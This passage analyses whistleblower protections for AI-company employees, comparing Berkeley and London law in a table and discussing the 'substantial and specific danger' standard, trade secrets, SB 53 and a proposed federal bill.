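The ban on confidentiality agreements in universities would not help her, because she works for an independent charity. Such an agreement could not stop her from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but it might stop her from telling friends or future colleagues about the harassment.

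| Place and status | Harassment by the director | Honest error in a safety evaluation | Suspected fraud over the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, employee | Protected | Usually not protected | Protected |
| Berkeley, genuine contractor | Protected | Usually not protected | Not under the general statute |
| Berkeley, volunteer | Protected | Usually not protected | Not under the general statute |
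| London, employee or other worker | Protected | Protected if she reasonably believes harm is likely | Protected |
| London, self-employed | Usually not protected | Usually not protected | Usually not protected |
| London, volunteer | Usually not protected | Usually not protected | Usually not protected |

### The dispute over lawful dangers

Supporters of wider protection argue that the law changes too slowly to define every danger from AI in advance. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999. Courts took until 2005 to settle whether services like it were legal. Bullock and Arnold also imagine a company that learns its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds weak safeguards and releases it anyway. Nobody could be sure this was illegal, so an employee who warned the government might lose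 her job and have no legal remedy.

The federal bill uses a standard that has for decades protected US government employees who report substantial and specific dangers. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before they can speak. Bullock and Arnold add that the bill would cost companies very little, since it would not delay any product or require any safety test. The cost would be higher than they suggest if employers had to defend against many weak retaliation claims, but their basic point seems right.

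Employers' most obvious worry is that a disgruntled employee could take trade secrets and present them as a safety warning. An archived guide from a California regulator, *Who is a "Whistleblower"?*, states that the state's law does not protect private employees who reveal a trade secret. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a warning often needn't reveal one. An employee can report that a model failed a weapons test without explaining how the company trained it. If the evidence does include trade secrets, federal law already lets her give it to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A new statute would have to extend this exception to dangers that break no law.

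The federal bill further limits the risk by protecting reports made inside the company or to government, but not those made to journalists or watchdog groups. OpenAI's dispute with the three people it dismissed in October 2026 was partly over contact with outside safety organisations, which neither SB 53 nor the bill lists as protected recipients. This protects companies' secrets but has a real drawback, because outside evaluators may understand a technical warning better than a government lawyer would.

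The standard "substantial and specific" danger is vague. An employer cannot easily tell in advance which dangers meet it, so it may hesitate to discipline someone who has leaked confidential information for no good reason. Employees face the same uncertainty and have more to lose if they guess wrong. SB 53 reduces the uncertainty for employers by setting a threshold of 50 people, but increases it for employees, who have to estimate the harm from something that has not happened yet.

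The federal bill also requires that the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Employers can reasonably argue that they should have a chance to fix a problem before an employee goes to the government. Gitau and colleagues want to remove this wording because no other federal whistleblower law has it and because a company could cite any token response as a defence. Congress could instead define a reasonable time for the company to act, with an exception for urgent dangers.

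According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, industry groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, but Anthropic supported it. Their positions concerned the whole bill, so they are weak evidence of what companies think about whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold found little public opposition to the federal bill in mid-2025.

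Even a well-drafted law would not persuade everyone to report, because protection from retaliation does little for people who expect to be ignored. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. A wider law would therefore also need an agency with the expertise to assess warnings and the power to act on them.
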